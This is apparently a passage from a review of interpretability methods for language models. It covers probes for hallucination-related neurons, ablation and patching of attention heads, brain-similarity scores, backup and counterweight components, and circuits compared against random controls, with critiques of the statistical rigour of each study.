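They took 2,000 questions from each of three datasets, sampled ten answers to each question, and kept only the questions with ten right answers or none. They then trained a sparse probe, a classifier restricted to few inputs, to distinguish the two groups using the activity of Gemma 3 4B's 348,160 neurons. The probe selected nine neurons for general trivia (TriviaQA), eight for biomedical questions (BioASQ) and four for web searches (NQ-Open). Given one hallucinated and one correct case, it ranked them correctly 81%, 97% and 63% of the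 time, respectively.

The probe's L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights, makes the probe sparse but also makes its choice among similar neurons arbitrary. Suppose two neurons have identical activity and the best prediction needs a total weight of 2. The weights (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) all give the same prediction and the same penalty. If the second neuron's activity is 1% stronger, putting a weight of 1.98 on that neuron alone gives the same prediction with the smallest penalty, so the first neuron gets a weight of zero although it carries the same information. Another sample of questions could reverse the choice. An L2 penalty, which adds up the squared weights, spreads the weight across both neurons, because 1² + 1² is less than 2².

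Cavus and colleagues propose five checks. They describe the thresholds as rough guidelines.

| Check | Warning sign | Result for Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with neurons that the probe left out | More than about 30% of selected neurons have a correlation above 0.7 | 19 of 22 neurons |
| Selection repeated on five resampled training sets | Average overlap below 70% | 45% to 69% |
| Comparison with an L2 probe's top neurons | Less than half in common | 0% to 25% |
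| Suppression compared with random neurons from the same layers | No greater effect than random neurons | Accuracy 2.4 points lower than in the intact model |
| Selection repeated on other datasets and models | Overlap near zero | 0% to 29% between datasets |

No neuron was selected for all three datasets, but the selections for trivia and biomedical questions shared four neurons. Random selections of the same sizes would share about 0.0002 neurons on average.

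The causal evidence comes from switching the selected neurons off or doubling their activity:

| Model and dataset | Intact model | Neurons off | Activity doubled | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

Cavus and colleagues conclude that the selected neurons have a causal effect beyond that of random ones, but these numbers are only weak evidence for this. Their significance test compares suppression with the intact model, not with the random baseline. On TriviaQA, the random baseline was 1.4 points below the intact model. In MedGemma, it was 1.8 points above, a larger shift than the 0.9 points attributed to the selected neurons.

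Switching these neurons off and doubling them both lowered accuracy in both models. If the neurons caused hallucinations, doubling them should lower accuracy but switching them off should raise it, so the result looks more like mild general damage. But the probe can also select neurons that indicate correct answers, and switching those off could reduce accuracy too. Cavus and colleagues didn't test the models' other abilities, and they call such tests the most important next step.

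The probe could still detect hallucinations. Although trained on trivia, it also worked on biomedical questions, where it ranked pairs correctly 87% of the time. The selected neurons probably belong to larger groups that carry the same signal. Cavus and colleagues suggest a stricter control in which neurons closely correlated with the selected ones are suppressed instead. If that had the same effect, the selected neurons would not be special.

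### Necessity and sufficiency measured separately

Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, compared prediction and causation more directly. Their prompts contain a website's domain name and IP address, and five language models had to copy one of them. A control prompt contains the same record but asks what category it belongs to. For each head, they measured

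N = log p(answer, retrieval prompt) − log p(answer, retrieval prompt with the head's control output)

S = log p(answer, control prompt with the head's retrieval output) − log p(answer, control prompt).

N measures necessity, or how much the answer weakens when the head's output comes from the control prompt. S measures sufficiency, or how much the head's output promotes the answer when the prompt doesn't ask for it. The two can differ, as with the gate-on and gate-off masks, because a head with a duplicate may be sufficient but not necessary. Kadir and colleagues ranked heads by N + S, so a head could qualify by scoring high on only one.

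They also kept a head only if removing it harmed retrieval more than it harmed three control tasks on average. After a further check for heads that merely respond to networking words, one to nine heads remained in each model.

Within these heads, they ranked single output dimensions, which they call neurons, in two ways: by the effect of ablating them and by how well their activity predicts that a prompt asks for network information. The two rankings agreed on the top neuron in only one of the five models. Detectors built on single neurons failed on an independent dataset, where three of the five did worse than chance, while detectors built on whole heads still ranked at least 97% of pairs correctly. Held-out data from the original source did not expose this weakness in every model, so such data are a weaker test than data collected elsewhere.

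### Where heads look and whether the model needs them

In vision-language models, which answer questions about images, researchers often look for the heads that find the relevant part of an image by measuring how strongly each head attends to it. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, tested such heads in Qwen3-VL-8B.

They ranked the heads in 12 ways, by combining:

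- two kinds of question, which identify part of an image by its position or by a description, such as "Find the truck";
- three sources of attention, which are the last token of the prompt, the tokens of the question or the tokens of the answer;
- two image collections, comics and photographs.

Each selected set contained the top 100 heads, about 9% of the total. Two halves of the same data gave sets with 96 to 99 heads in common, but changing the source of attention typically left only 49 in common. A method can therefore select nearly the same heads from different samples and still depend heavily on a choice the researcher made beforehand.

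Kadir and Sonntag measured necessity by preventing the selected heads from attending to the image while the model answered a multiple-choice question about it. The score is the fall in the probability of the right answer, minus the fall when the image is unrelated to the question. To measure steering, they showed four photographs and forced the heads to attend to one of them:

steering score = average of [ P(c | heads forced towards c's photograph) − P(c | heads forced towards another) ],

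where c is the right answer. These are results for sets selected with photographs, next to the averages for random sets from the same layers:

| Selected heads | Necessity | Random sets | Steering | Random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description, question tokens | 0.126 | −0.001 | 0.148 | 0.147 |
| Position, last token | −0.002 | 0.000 | 0.159 | 0.092 |
| Most attention to images overall | −0.002 | −0.001 | – | – |

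The 100 heads that attend most to images were unnecessary, at least as a group. Those selected by attention from the question's tokens were necessary, with an effect 19 standard deviations above the average of 250 random sets. When these heads could not attend to the image, the model still gave the right answer a probability of 0.88, down from 0.995, so it has other ways of getting the information.

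General damage doesn't explain this result. Kadir and Sonntag tested five sets that seemed likely to disrupt the model, including whole layers and 400 random heads, and none scored above 0.025 for necessity. When they instead blocked attention to text, the probability of the right answer to a text question fell by 0.72 with 200 random heads and by 0.65 with the selected heads. Without the random heads for comparison, the drop of 0.65 might have been taken as evidence that the selected heads were essential for reading text.

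No selected set steered better than all of its random control sets from the same layers. The steering scores of individual random sets ranged from −0.34 to 0.84, so a comparison with only one of them could support almost any conclusion. Two earlier studies of visual heads each used a single random set. Kadir and Sonntag also used only one when they extended their tests to five more models, though this matters less for necessity, where random sets score close to zero.

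They also tried random sets matched for attention to images as well as for layer. Four of the selected sets steered better than all 20 of these random sets, but had not beaten all the sets matched for layer alone. Closer matching usually makes a test stricter, but here it made the selected heads look better. Since the scores of both kinds of random set varied widely, 20 sets were probably too few for a reliable comparison.

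The number of random sets also limits how small a p-value can be. With 20 sets, the minimum is 1/21, or 0.048, which is too high once it is multiplied by 12 to correct for testing 12 selections. With 250 sets, the minimum is 1/251, or about 0.004, and the corrected value is 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

The strength of the intervention also mattered. The main experiments added 10,000 to the attention scores for the chosen photograph, which forces nearly all of a head's attention onto it, including attention that would normally go to the text. In a pilot that added only 3, the head sets selected by description tokens and by question tokens had steering scores of 0.87 and 0.79, each higher than all five random sets it was compared with. These heads may have a specific influence that the extreme intervention hides, but five random sets are too few to establish it.

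### Heads that resemble brain activity

When a model's activity resembles a human brain's, some researchers take this as a sign that the two perform similar computations. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) tested whether the attention heads whose activity is most similar to the brain's are also the ones the model needs.

The task is to complete an abstract pattern, for example by adding B to AAABAAA. People saw eight such patterns as rows of icons while the experimenters recorded their brain activity with scalp electrodes. For each pair of patterns, Pinier and colleagues calculated how different the brain's responses were, which gave 28 numbers. They did the same for every attention head in 17 language models. A head's brain score is the rank correlation between its 28 numbers and the brain's.

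They also estimated each head's causal effect by inserting its output from a normal prompt into a scrambled one and measuring how much the probability of the right answer rose. A third score measured whether a head represents the abstract pattern regardless of the words or symbols used. Brain scores were almost uncorrelated with causal effects (0.017 on average, and at most 0.077 in any model).

Pinier and colleagues then removed heads in the order given by each score and compared the model's accuracy with its accuracy after removing the same number of random heads. The table shows where the average extra loss of accuracy was greatest.

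| Heads removed first | Extra loss compared with random heads | Share of heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Largest causal effect | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Best representation of the pattern | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Most similar to brain activity | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

Removing brain-like heads hurt performance more than removing random heads in 15 of the 17 models, so brain-like heads are not purely correlates. But performance depends on them much less than on the heads with the largest causal effects. This is partly expected because only the latter were ranked by causal effects on the same task.

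Many of the brain-like heads attend to the symbol that occurs only once in the sequence, which is the right answer in five of the eight patterns. But removing 800 such heads from Llama-3.1-70B reduced accuracy only from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads typically reduced it to below 50%. Evidently, a head can attend to the right answer without contributing much to the model's accuracy.

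The finding that these heads matter less than random ones needs a further control, because Pinier and colleagues used five random sets for each comparison and matched them only for size. If the selected heads are concentrated in layers where ablation does little harm, the difference could reflect their location. They acknowledge this, and add that other heads may do overlapping work, so a small effect from ablation doesn't prove that a head does nothing.

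### How backup components hide a real cause

The best-known example of heads doing overlapping work is the IOI circuit, where backup heads took over when Wang and colleagues removed the name movers. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation on ordinary text in several models, though it was noisy and incomplete. Kadir and Sonntag's results suggest another form of overlap. Intervening on small random subsets of their necessary heads (9 to 29 heads each) had no detectable effect, although intervening on the full sets did.

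A researcher can distinguish a correlate from a cause that has backups by preventing the backups from responding. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes this approach for IOI in GPT-2 small. As the experimenters removed more of the main heads, the known backup heads responded more strongly, while matched random heads stayed the same. Holding eight suspected backup heads at their normal outputs then lowered the model's preference for the right name by 0.90. Adversarial ablation can miss such backups, just as it can miss any redundant circuit.

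Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that backup components already work against the main component in the intact model, and that ablation removes what they were opposing rather than switching them on. They tested this in four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried a little over half of the effect on the answer.

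Instead of simply removing the core's signal, they varied its strength λ. At λ = 1 the core has its normal activity, at λ = 0 its activity is halfway between the values for the true and false versions of the statement, and at λ = −1 it has the value for the opposite version. The contribution of a later component r was close to a straight line,

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ.

If γ_r is negative, the component is a counterweight. Suppose the core adds 5λ to the score for the right answer, and a counterweight adds 1 − 3λ. In the intact model (λ = 1), the total is 5 − 2 = 3. Removing the core's signal (λ = 0) leaves 0 + 1 = 1. The score falls by only 2, although the core contributed 5.

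Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the results at intermediate strengths fairly well. If a component switched on only after serious damage, its response would stay level and then rise. On IOI, seven of the ten heads that could be tested followed a line, and all seven were counterweights. The growing response in *Conditional Co-Ablation* is compatible with counterweights, since they also respond more as more of the signal disappears.

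The straight line held only between λ = −1 and λ = 1. The share of counterweights may differ among other components, because Ahmad and colleagues selected ones whose weights promote or suppress words for truth or falsity. Their results also explain why ablations can be hard to compare. Zero, mean and resampling ablation each set the core to a different λ, which varies from prompt to prompt, so researchers can remove the same neuron by different methods and measure different effects.

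### Comparing circuits with random circuits

Whole circuits can also be compared with random controls. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) compared published circuits with 100 random ones, each built from paths connecting the model's input to its output. The circuits for IOI and Greater-Than matched the model's behaviour better than random circuits containing up to 90% of the model's edges. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou et al., 2024) later used a similar control for the circuits found by its own search method.

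Shi and colleagues also set three stricter tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the model should be equally likely to score higher than each other on a prompt.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the complement's scores should have no relation to the model's.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to it.

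Two circuits in compiled models passed all three tests. A circuit for repeating earlier text passed independence and minimality, the Docstring circuit passed only minimality, and the IOI and Greater-Than circuits passed none. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and half of the Greater-Than circuit's without much effect on the circuits' scores.

In the removal tests for IOI and Greater-Than, replacing the activations along every edge in the model did less damage than replacing only those in the circuit. This happened with resampling but not with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

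*MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) used related checks on circuits found by reinforcement learning. A program learned to remove edges from GPT-2 small on 12 tasks, and Khadka then applied it to seven new ones. The circuits it found had between 480 and 1,175 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges. Khadka checked that removing each circuit destroyed the behaviour, that a random circuit of the same size failed, and that the circuit contained the components known from earlier research.

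All seven circuits passed. Removing them gave faithfulness scores between −0.05 and 0.04, and the random circuits scored 0.00. For the six tasks with known components, the circuits included 42 of the 44 components.

These checks are easier to pass than they look. A random selection of 2% or 3% of the edges may not connect the input to the output, so almost any working circuit will beat it, including one for a nonsense task. Khadka also didn't remove random circuits for comparison. And counting recovered components doesn't penalise extra ones, so a circuit that touched 80% of all heads and MLP blocks would contain about 80% of any list of these components by chance.

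A more demanding comparison used the edges with the highest estimated importance, which the program had received as a starting point. On nine of ten tasks, the program's circuit was at least as faithful as the same number of top-ranked edges. Khadka then deleted the edges in each circuit that were not among those top-ranked edges, and faithfulness fell on nine of the ten tasks. The program had therefore found useful edges that were ranked too low, which a comparison with random circuits could not have shown.
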